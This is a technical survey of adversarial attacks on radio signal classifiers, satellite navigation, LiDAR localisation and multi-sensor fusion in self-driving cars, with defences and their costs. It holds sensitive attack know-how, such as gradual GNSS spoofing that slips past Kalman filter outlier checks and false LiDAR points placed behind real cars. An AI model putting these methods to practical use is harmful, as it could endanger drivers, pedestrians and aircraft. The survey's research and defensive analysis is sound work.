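Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, showed that adversarial examples work against modulation classifiers. They measured the strength of an attack by its perturbation-to-signal ratio, in decibels:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(P_v / P_x)

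where P_v is the power of the perturbation and P_x is the power of the signal. At −10 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. If the signal is itself ten times as strong as the background noise, the perturbation is exactly as strong as the noise and therefore hard to notice.

Their white-box attack used the network's gradient to find the weakest perturbation that made it mistake a given signal for any of the other ten types. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, the network mislabelled every signal, at all three noise levels they tested. The attacker must know the signal in advance for this to work, so they also designed a "universal" perturbation that works on many signals. They calculated the most damaging direction of change for each signal in a small sample, then used the direction these had most in common. At −10 decibels, it cut the network's accuracy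 by half. It worked nearly as well when they designed it on a substitute network and shifted it in time at random.

Random noise did much less damage than an adversarial attack of equal power. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) measured the difference using the one-step gradient attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. At −10 decibels, the attack pushed accuracy below the 9 percent expected from guessing. Random noise had to be 8 decibels stronger, or about six times as powerful, to do the same. An attacker who optimises the interference therefore needs much less power, but a jammer with enough power can still defeat the classifier using random noise.

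Flowers and colleagues also compared networks that took 128, 256 or 512 samples at a time. Without an attack, the longest input gave the highest accuracy. Once the perturbation was stronger than about −15 decibels, the order reversed and the shortest input did best. Larger inputs also made the invented pedestrian classifier easier to fool.

### What changes over the air

In these experiments, the researchers added the perturbation to the numbers inside the receiver. A real attacker has to transmit it, and the path to the receiver (the "channel") changes its strength and phase. At 2.4 gigahertz, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres. If the attacker's path becomes about 6 centimetres longer while the transmitter's path stays the same, the perturbation arrives half a cycle later than planned. This reverses the sign of every element, which tends to push the network towards the correct label.

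Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated this problem. They describe the received signal as

r = H_s · x + H_a · δ + n

where x is the transmitted signal, δ is the perturbation and n is noise. H_s and H_a represent the effects of the transmitter's channel and the attacker's channel. A weak perturbation designed without considering H_a had almost no effect on accuracy.

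One remedy is to divide each element of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it, so that the perturbation arrives as planned. But this puts most of the power into the elements that the channel weakens most. Kim and colleagues got better results by correcting the phase and concentrating power where the channel is strong. Suppose two elements would affect the network's score equally, but the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. Division puts 99 percent of the power into the weakened element, while their method puts 99 percent into the other and shifts the score about five times as far with the same total power.

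These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the network, the signal and the channel, and could synchronise the perturbation with the signal. When the team relaxed these assumptions, knowing the channel was more useful than knowing the exact signal. An attacker who knew only the channel's general statistics and used a substitute network with one extra layer did about as badly as one who ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box attack had done much better, but its test included no such channel.

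Timing and frequency errors also weaken an attack. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a four-sample delay raised the network's accuracy by 20 percent when the perturbation was at −12 decibels. A frequency error of a thousandth of the sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10 percent. Universal perturbations avoid much of the timing problem but must still pass through the channel.

### Hiding from an eavesdropper

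*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) proposes that a transmitter can also protect its communications by adding a perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. The perturbation and the signal stay aligned because they take the same path, but the intended receiver must still be able to decode the message.

Keeping the message readable is easier with simple modulations. At an average power of 1, BPSK's two points on a graph of I and Q are 2 units apart, while neighbouring points in 16QAM are 0.63 apart. A perturbation that leaves a BPSK message readable can therefore push a 16QAM symbol closer to a neighbouring point than to the correct one.

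Flowers and colleagues simulated this trade-off. With BPSK, a perturbation at −8 decibels nearly always fooled an eavesdropper that had clear reception. The transmitter needed about 2 decibels more power, an increase of nearly 60 percent, to keep the intended receiver's error rate unchanged. An eavesdropper with a noisier signal still recognised the modulation 20 percent of the time, because the noise disrupted the perturbation. Hiding QPSK required about 4 decibels more power, or 2.5 times as much. With 16QAM, a perturbation at −4 decibels corrupted about 16 percent of the bits even without noise, and often harmed the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

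### Tests with real radios

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded signals from ten commercial transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for devices such as sensors. They attacked networks trained to tell the transmitters apart. When the attacker had full knowledge of one network, a one-step attack made it misidentify the sender of 87.2 percent of the messages, and repeating the step raised this to 96.2 percent. In a targeted attack, up to 98.9 percent of messages appeared to come from a device the attacker chose, which could let an untrusted device pass as a trusted one.

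Ma and colleagues then tried a universal perturbation under more realistic conditions. They designed it on a different network with signals from other devices, and allowed for the passage of time and the need to attack in real time. It still caused errors in 81.7 percent of messages. However, they added it digitally after the receiver had processed the signals, which they describe as the worst case for the victim. The success rate could be much lower if an attacker had to transmit the perturbation.

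Hardware tests of transmitted attacks are rare. *SATversary* (2025), a paper on identifying satellite transmitters, describes two earlier attempts with software-defined radios, in which software controls the signal. One used eight radios to try to make a classifier accept an attacker's messages, and the other had "limited success".

### Defences and their cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked signals. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) warns that adversarial training generalises poorly to new kinds of attack, and that many defences assume the channel will be the same as in training.

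Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, instead clean the signal before classifying it. They train a second network on mixtures of clean signals and random noise:

x_t = t · x + (1 − t) · e

where x is the clean signal, e is the noise and t is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to recover x from the mixture. To clean a new signal, the operator gives the network the signal and a value of t. A lower value makes the network remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the signal's own detail. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 24 types of modulation after this cleaning. PGD is an attack that repeats the gradient step, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

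| Value of t | No attack | PGD, weakest setting | PGD, strongest setting | DeepFool, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43.6% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 71.5% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise. This value probably lowers accuracy on clean signals by more than ten percentage points compared with no defence, since accuracy was still rising at 0.90. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy even more, to a calculated figure of about 63.5 percent, and the trained network correctly classified only 30.2 percent of signals under the strongest DeepFool attack. Training took 14.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours for the cleaning network.

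An important gap in the comparison is that the team reports no adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knew about the cleaning network could include it when calculating the perturbation. One result suggests that the tested attacks did not include the network. AutoAttack combines four methods and is meant to be a harder test than PGD, but it left accuracy higher, at 46.7 percent compared with 42.3 percent for PGD on the weakest setting.

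Kim and colleagues tested a defence called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the training signals. Small amounts of noise improved accuracy with and without an attack, but training took longer. After training, the network can also classify 20 noisy copies of a signal and return a label only if the vote is decisive. In one example, 14 copies received the correct label and 6 the attacker's label, so the network gave no answer. A decisive vote can still be wrong, because a strong enough perturbation could make the network give all 20 copies the same wrong label.

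Other defences look for signals with unusual statistics. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) combines noisy training with a system that refuses to label suspicious inputs, and *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) applies such a system to universal perturbations. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a network element that flags attacked signals. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) detects an attack, identifies the most important parts of the signal, and then adjusts the network. Rejecting unusual signals is a particular problem in electronic warfare, because an unfamiliar signal may come from a real radar that the operator needs to find.

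These defences protect a network after training. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) examines backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training so that a trigger in a signal later makes the network mislabel it. The attack was robust against several existing countermeasures.

Several receivers in different places could compare their labels and treat a disagreement as a possible sign of an attack. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second one with a different channel. But when the attacker knew both channels, a single perturbation fooled both receivers. Extra receivers would help less against a transmitter that disguises its own signal, because the perturbation reaches every receiver along with the message. Flowers and colleagues suggest that a single receiver could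 classify the same signal several times with small changes in timing and frequency. This takes more computing power, which would limit how much of the radio spectrum a small device could monitor in real time.

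## Satellite navigation and position estimates

A self-driving car uses its estimated position to compare what its sensors detect with a stored map of lanes, traffic lights and signs, so an error in that estimate shifts every detected object relative to the map. Baidu's Apollo, for example, discards LiDAR points outside the mapped road. If the position estimate is 2 metres too far to the left, a pedestrian standing 1 metre inside the left edge of the road appears to be 1 metre outside it, and the software could discard the pedestrian's LiDAR points.

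A false position can also steer the car, because Apollo keeps to the centre of its lane. If the estimate drifts to the right, the car corrects by moving to the left. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, calculated that an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road and 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane. Perfect object detection would not prevent this, because Apollo relied on the position estimate alone to tell whether the car was leaving its lane. Drones and small ground robots can usually tolerate larger errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that self-driving cars depend more on combining several sensors because they need to know their position to within a lane.

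### Position from signal delays

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal. The signal takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. Its clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρ_i = √((x − x_i)² + (y − y_i)² + (z − z_i)²) + c · b

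where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (x_i, y_i, z_i) is the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An attacker who delays every signal equally changes only b, the clock error. To move the position, they have to change the delays by different amounts. A change of 10 nanoseconds in one signal alters that distance by 3 metres.

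Satellite navigation signals are easy to drown out. Hunt (2026), in the CNN report *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. A jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer than the satellites, so with similar antennas it can match their signals with a millionth of the power. Attackers can also spoof civilian signals, because the format is public and, at least when Shen and colleagues wrote in 2020, GPS did not authenticate them. The attacker transmits a stronger imitation, and the receiver locks onto it.

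A sudden spoof might move the reported position by 500 metres in a second, which a simple speed check would catch. A gradual spoof starts at the true position and moves away slowly, so each new position is plausible given the last. Range-gate pull-off uses the same method against radar.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

The best current figures come from data that aircraft record automatically and that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects. The table combines figures from IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) with those of Latvia's air traffic service, from bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

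| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Interference cases in Latvian airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | Not given |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

The increase may be levelling off in some places. Latvia recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5 percent fewer than a year earlier. But IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a significant increase since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. Hunt quotes a Zurich researcher's estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide.

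Counts of lost signals probably understate spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still reports a position. IATA is developing a separate measure of spoofing, but for now the evidence comes mainly from incident reports. IATA (2025) counted 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024. According to IATA (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193 percent. Some of this increase could reflect greater awareness among crews.

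IATA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews notice it later. False positions can trigger "pull up" warnings at a safe altitude, and the president of an international pilots' federation told CNN that he feared pilots would stop trusting these warnings. The effects can also outlast the interference, and in a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Figures for shipping are older. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016 onwards, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels.

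### How a false position enters the estimate

A self-driving car combines the satellite position with two other sources. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, and a LiDAR locator matches the current point cloud to a map. The usual way to combine them is a Kalman filter, a program that keeps an estimate of the position along with a measure of its uncertainty. It first uses the IMU to predict how far the car has moved. When a satellite or LiDAR position arrives, it shifts the prediction towards that position. In one dimension,

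new estimate = x + K · (z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

where x is the prediction, z is the measured position, P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the measurement. P and R are variances, the squares of the typical errors. The more uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement, the further the estimate moves.

Before using a measurement, the filter checks whether it is an outlier. A common rule rejects the measurement if

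(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 5 centimetres and the satellite position has one of 10 centimetres. P is then 0.0025, R is 0.01 and K is 0.2. The filter rejects a false position 10 metres away because the test result is 8,000. The largest offset that passes is about 22 centimetres, which moves the estimate by only 4.4 centimetres. The next LiDAR positions move it back.

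If the prediction's typical error grows to 20 centimetres, K rises to 0.8 and the largest offset that passes is about 44 centimetres. One false position can now move the estimate by 35 centimetres, eight times as far. If the LiDAR locator is also uncertain, its R is large and it corrects little of this error. The next false position can then move the estimate further. Eventually the estimate is so far off that the filter rejects the true LiDAR position as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

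### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues studied the take-over effect in Apollo's positioning software, which was normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. They searched for the most damaging series of ten false satellite positions, sent one per second. With simulated sensor data free of noise, even the most damaging series moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. With data from a real four-minute drive in California, 76 percent of the series failed to push the car off the road, but 14 percent moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. The effect occurred mainly when ordinary noise and matching errors made both the filter and the LiDAR locator relatively uncertain.

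An attacker cannot see these uncertainties from outside. In FusionRipper, an attack Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker therefore follows the victim's car, applies a small constant offset and watches how the car moves. If it drifts towards the lane line, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. On one drive, this pushed the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in 98 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for the constant offset alone and 10 percent for the rapid increase alone.

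On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes succeeded in at least 97 percent of attempts to force the car off the road and at least 91.3 percent of attempts to put it in the wrong lane. These figures use the best attack settings for each drive, found by trying many combinations on that drive. With settings chosen from other drives, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent, respectively, which are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

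The team fed false positions into the software instead of spoofing a real car and, in a simulator, made a car running all of Apollo hit a road barrier and a stop sign. The attacker also has to track the victim's position to within a few centimetres. When the tracking and spoofing errors were three times as large as the team expected, success on one drive fell to 84.3 percent for the off-road attack and 74.2 percent for the wrong-lane attack. These results are from 2020, and Apollo's was the only production-grade system the team could obtain, so they don't show how today's commercial cars would respond.

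### Attacks on LiDAR positioning

LiDAR can provide a position without satellites. Software compares each point cloud with the previous ones or with a map and finds the movement that makes them line up. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) does this while building the map.

The damage from removing points depends on the surroundings. A long, flat wall beside the road fixes the car's distance from the wall but not its position along the road, because the points line up equally well if the car moves forward. Suppose 1,000 points lie on such walls and 50 lie on the front of a kiosk ahead. Only the 50 kiosk points fix the forward position, so removing them does far more damage than removing 50 points from a wall. In a street with buildings on all sides, useful points lie in many directions and one attacker can't reach them all. In open areas, useful points often lie close together, which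 makes them easier for one attacker to reach.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to find where on a route a vehicle is most vulnerable. In simulation, an attack from a location chosen by this method caused an average error of 14.1 metres when it disrupted real points and 11.0 metres when it added false ones, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 metres from random locations. The team then attacked a real ground vehicle from the roadside, using lasers to remove points or inject a false wall. The table gives the position errors for three common algorithms.

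| Algorithm | Real points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's summary gives errors of at least 4.2 metres, but that minimum holds for all three algorithms only when the attack removes points. Even the smallest error in the table is far above the 0.29 metres that would bring a car to the lane line on a local road, or the 0.74 metres that would do so on a motorway. However, the vehicle used only LiDAR to estimate its position, and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which probably left fewer distant features to match.

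Nagata and colleagues suggested adding an IMU as a defence. A year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* tested that defence against a stronger attack. The attacker injects a flat or corner-shaped wall and moves it back and forth, whereas the earlier attack used a fixed, curved wall. The new shape makes the matching errors point in the same direction, and each movement is small enough to pass the software's outlier filter. The error builds up over many small steps, as in gradual satellite spoofing.

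In simulated attacks on recorded drives, *D-SLAMSpoof* caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a fixed wall. Two of the three algorithms also used an IMU, so adding inertial data alone did not solve the problem. In an indoor test with real lasers, the success rate was nearly 100 percent for all three algorithms, but this was measured by running each algorithm 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. The attack needs a LiDAR with a predictable scan, so random firing times would make it much harder.

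### Matching camera images to a map

Some drones switch to camera navigation when they lose the satellite signal. Software estimates the drone's position by finding where the camera's view best matches stored images, such as satellite photographs. Over water, sand or fresh snow, there may be too little detail to match. Repeating patterns can also make the position ambiguous. For example, a picture of a ploughed field matches almost equally well when it slides along the furrows. Darkness, fog, new buildings or a change of season can also make the view differ from the stored images.

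Without a map, the software can estimate position by adding up the small movements between successive images, but the errors add up too. If they amount to 1 percent of the distance, the drone is 100 metres off course after 10 kilometres. An attacker could increase the error by blinding the camera. The camera attacks described earlier mostly targeted systems that recognise or follow objects, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well map-matching would resist such attacks.

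### Checking the signal and the movement

An antenna array can detect a spoofer by the direction of its signals. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its imitations from one place. The receiver compares the phase of each signal at two antennas:

φ = 2π · a · sin θ / λ

where φ is the phase difference, a is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength and θ is the signal's angle from the line at right angles to the pair. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a signal from directly overhead arrives in step, while one from 30 degrees to the side arrives a quarter of a cycle out of step. If signals that should come from different satellites all show the same difference, they probably come from one transmitter. An array can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. Several spoofers in different places are harder to detect, and the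 array takes up more space and costs more than a single antenna.

Authentication gives the satellite signal a cryptographic code that an attacker cannot forge. It does not stop jamming or replay attacks, in which the attacker records real signals and sends them again. If the attacker replays all the signals together, the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that recorded them, with an extra clock error. In 2020, Shen and colleagues expected authentication to require major changes to both satellites and receivers.

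Satellite and laser spoofing don't affect inertial sensors, which don't depend on outside signals, but inertial errors grow quickly. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ · 0.01 · t², which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An inertial check can therefore catch a sudden jump in position but may miss a spoof that drifts no faster than the inertial error. Aircraft crews can also check their position against ground-based radio beacons or with air traffic control. For cars, Shen and colleagues proposed using a separate camera to monitor the lane markings, since both of their attacks make the car cross a line.

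ISD-SLAM, the defence proposed with *D-SLAMSpoof*, keeps the inertial data separate from the LiDAR estimate so that it can compare them. It calculates

D = w₁ · E_direction + w₂ · E_speed

where E_direction and E_speed measure how far the two sources disagree about the vehicle's direction and speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights set in advance. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and relies on the inertial sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one. Unlike an earlier defence by the same group, it does not need the LiDAR's raw waveform.

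In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected attacks with 96 percent precision and 97 percent recall, and it stopped the position error from growing sharply. The team has not tested the defence on a real vehicle, and choosing the weights is difficult if the route is unknown. The software joins the two paths by assuming constant velocity during the gap, which could be wrong if the vehicle braked or turned. The team also reports no tests against adaptive attacks. An attacker who shifted the estimate by only 5 centimetres per second might stay below the threshold and would still move it 3 metres in a minute.

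## What combining sensors protects and what it exposes

Self-driving cars combine cameras, LiDAR and radar because these sensors fail in different conditions. This combination, known as sensor fusion, also helps against most of the attacks described so far, which affect only one sensor. It helps much less if the software relies mainly on the attacked sensor, or if an attack affects several sensors at once.

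### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' data before it detects objects. It uses the known positions of the camera and the LiDAR on the car to work out which pixel each LiDAR point falls on. A neural network then detects objects in the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their finished lists of objects. Many designs fall between the two, passing each sensor's data through a separate network and merging the results before the final detection step.

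Late fusion needs a rule for deciding whether two detections belong to the same object. Khan and colleagues describe a common one, in which the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image and accepts a match if

(area the two boxes share) / (total area they cover) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and one lies 10 pixels to the side of the other. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6 and they match at a threshold of 0.5. The rule compares the boxes only within the image, where distance does not appear, and an attacker can exploit this.

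In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the driving systems Apollo and Autoware.ai, which both used late fusion with hand-written rules. Such a system is easier to debug because engineers can inspect each detector separately.

### A vote among three sensors

The simplest rule for combining sensors is a majority vote. Suppose a car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and reports a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. If a printed patch hides the pedestrian from the camera, the car still reports the pedestrian because the LiDAR and radar both detect them. If something hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the LiDAR, the car misses the pedestrian even though the radar detects them.

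If each sensor misses 10 percent of pedestrians and the misses are independent, the vote fails in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

of cases. Now suppose that in 5 percent of scenes a shared cause also blinds the camera and the LiDAR together. The failure rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7 percent, nearly three times as high.

The car could instead report a pedestrian whenever any one sensor does. It would then still detect the pedestrian despite the shared failure, but a phantom in a single sensor could make it brake. Requiring all three sensors to agree would stop most phantoms, but an attacker could hide a pedestrian by fooling any one of them. Once an attacker controls two of the three sensors, no voting rule can prevent both phantoms and hidden pedestrians.

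### Attacks that fusion stops

Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that a printed patch on a valuable target would not fool a synthetic aperture radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They therefore expect multiple sensors to defeat most adversarial attacks. They base this expectation on how the sensors work and did not test it on a combined system.

Experimental evidence from car perception systems supports the idea that combining sensors can help protect against spoofing of one sensor. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added the points of a false car to recorded LiDAR data without changing the camera images. Three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors they tested this way generally reported the false car less than 5 percent of the time. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly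 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

### When one sensor dominates

Software often gives more weight to one sensor than to another. Suppose a system adds 80 percent of the camera's confidence to 20 percent of the radar's and reports an object if the total is above 0.5. With both sensors at 0.9, the total is 0.9. If an attack cuts the camera's confidence to 0.1, the total drops to 0.26 and the system misses the object. It would miss the object even if the radar's confidence were 1. If the radar's confidence drops to zero instead, the total is 0.72 and the system still reports the object.

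*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of imbalance in five publicly available systems. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances across the image. The researchers digitally altered recorded driving data, one sensor at a time, without knowledge of the models' internals. They blurred or distorted camera images and moved, removed or added radar points. The table gives mAP before and after the strongest version of each attack.

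| Attack | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical blur | 36.3% → 27.2% | 47.3% → 35.4% |
| Camera: distorting lens | 36.3% → 27.0% | 47.3% → 36.6% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 38.0% → 36.5% | 57.5% → 53.0% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 38.0% → 37.0% | 57.5% → 55.9% |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 38.0% → 37.2% | 57.5% → 53.7% |

The camera and radar tests began from different scores, and the team does not explain why, so only the size of each drop can be compared. The gap between camera and radar effects was wider for distance estimates. The strongest vertical blur at least doubled the average distance error of all three systems and multiplied it by five in one of them, while the worst radar errors raised it by 13 to 21 percent.

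Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors typically find candidate objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match them. The detectors resist radar attacks, including false radar points, largely because they make little use of radar. For the same reason, radar cannot recover an object that the camera missed, which limits how much it can help when the camera is under attack.

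The camera attacks may have been more damaging than the table shows. The team altered only the front camera's images, although the cars in this dataset carry six cameras. Both detectors' scores levelled off at about three-quarters of their original value, however strong the blur. If the scores also count objects seen by the other cameras, the detectors may have lost nearly everything in front of the car. But there is no fair way to match the strength of a blur to that of a radar error, so the tests cannot give an exact ratio between the damage from camera attacks and the damage from radar attacks.

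These crude attacks degraded the whole image. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024) describes a more deliberate attack, which Khan and colleagues classify as an attack on fusion models through the camera alone. As RAND notes, a patch does not fool a radar or a LiDAR, but it may still fool the combined network if that network depends mostly on the image. Similarly, adding a visible-light camera to a thermal one reduced the false pedestrians that a heat lamp created but did not eliminate them.

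### False points in line with a real car

An attacker who can reach only the LiDAR can still make its data agree with the camera. A single camera image shows a car's direction but does not directly measure its distance. The car's box in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. False LiDAR points anywhere in this frustum line up with the real car in the image. The software may then match the camera's detection to the false points and place the car at the wrong distance.

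In one example from Hallyburton and colleagues, a car returned 238 LiDAR points. The team added 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 metres behind it, and a camera-LiDAR detector reported the car at the false position instead of the real one. The attacker needs to know roughly where the car is but nothing about the detection software.

The team simulated more than 75 million variations of this frustum attack on recorded street scenes, using seven detectors, four of which combined a camera with LiDAR. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one variation with up to 200 points created a phantom, whichever detector they used. The minimum number of points needed averaged less than 20 for nearly all detectors. At 35 metres, some variation also made about half of the real cars disappear from every detector except EPNET.

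These figures describe the best variation for each car, which a real attacker would have to choose in advance. In a physical test, the team used a laser to place false points at chosen distances behind a parked car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving. They used an older LiDAR with a predictable firing sequence, which many newer models lack.

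Defences designed for LiDAR spoofing did not stop the frustum attack, and one of them created a new weakness. This defence rejects a detected object if too many laser points seem to have passed through it, since a solid car should block the beam. An attacker can therefore make it reject a real car by placing false points behind the car. In simulation, this worked against more than 40 percent of cars at 50 metres. Radar should be more useful if the software gives its measurements enough weight, because it measures the real car's distance independently.

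### One object that fools several sensors

Changing an object's shape changes both its LiDAR points and its appearance in a camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues used this to design a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car that neither sensor's detector would report. They had full knowledge of the detectors. A program started with an ordinary 3D model, simulated how a camera and a LiDAR would record it, and then moved points on its surface by about 3 centimetres on average to lower both detectors' confidence. The result looked like a slightly damaged version of the original.

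| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone added digitally to street scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Detected in 100 of 100 scenes | Missed in 100 of 100 |
| Printed cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 |
| Printed cone on a miniature road | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Camera and LiDAR | No crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

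The team counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered the object. Random dents of similar size worked in only 8 percent of the street scenes, so success depends on the particular shape and not on damage in general. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time.

The physical evidence is weaker than the evidence from simulations. The team lost access to their test vehicle before they could test both sensors at full scale. Their miniature test represented a cone only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, which is shorter than the braking distance at normal speeds. They tested only late fusion. They also used only small objects, because a full-sized car would be hard to print, so the results do not establish that a pedestrian or a lorry could be hidden from both sensors.

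Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent, and retraining one of the camera detectors on altered objects reduced it to 69 percent. The team did not test either defence against an adaptive attack. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in different positions, but changing an object's shape also changes its radar echo. Khan and colleagues cite *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used reflective objects, such as ones wrapped in metal foil, to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

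### A coordinated phantom in a digital test

Few researchers have studied attacks on several sensors at once. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attacked systems that combine sensors, and some of those interfered with only one sensor. The reviewers also found 16 papers that proposed defences involving several sensors, but criticised this work for giving no evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. Experiments with coordinated attacks are expensive, and companies rarely let outsiders examine how their vehicles combine sensor data.

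To illustrate the gap, they proposed a phantom attack that would shine an infrared image of a pedestrian into the camera's view and add false LiDAR points in the same place. Timing would be difficult because, by their estimate, the two signals would have to arrive within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 80 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the attack only digitally, without a laser or a real sensor. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded camera images and added matching clusters of points to the LiDAR data. In the example they show, the software reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. They give no success rate and acknowledge that sunlight, filters on car cameras and the timing of laser pulses could weaken a real attack.

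It is also unclear whether the test involved fusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector they used, PointPillars, a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as LiDAR-only. Unless Khan and colleagues modified it, the false points alone could have produced the phantom. Altering only the camera image in one test and only the LiDAR data in another would settle the question.

### Following objects over time

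A car also combines its latest measurements with earlier ones. A tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, matches new detections to these predictions and updates each object's position and speed. It usually waits for several detections before adding an object to its list, and keeps the object for a while after the detections stop.

These delays make hiding an object harder than creating one. Suppose a tracker runs ten times a second, adds an object after three detections in a row and deletes it after ten misses in a row. If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of frames until it succeeds k times in a row is

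(1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) · p^k)

With p at 50 percent, a phantom gets onto the list after an average of 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. Removing a real object takes an average of 2,046 frames, or nearly three and a half minutes. If p rises to 90 percent, removing it takes only about 19 frames. In practice, successes tend to come in runs, so an attack with p at 50 percent would probably remove the object sooner than calculated here.

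A tracker gives no such protection if the attack works from the start. In the simulator tests by Cao, Wang and colleagues, the detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker never had an object to track.

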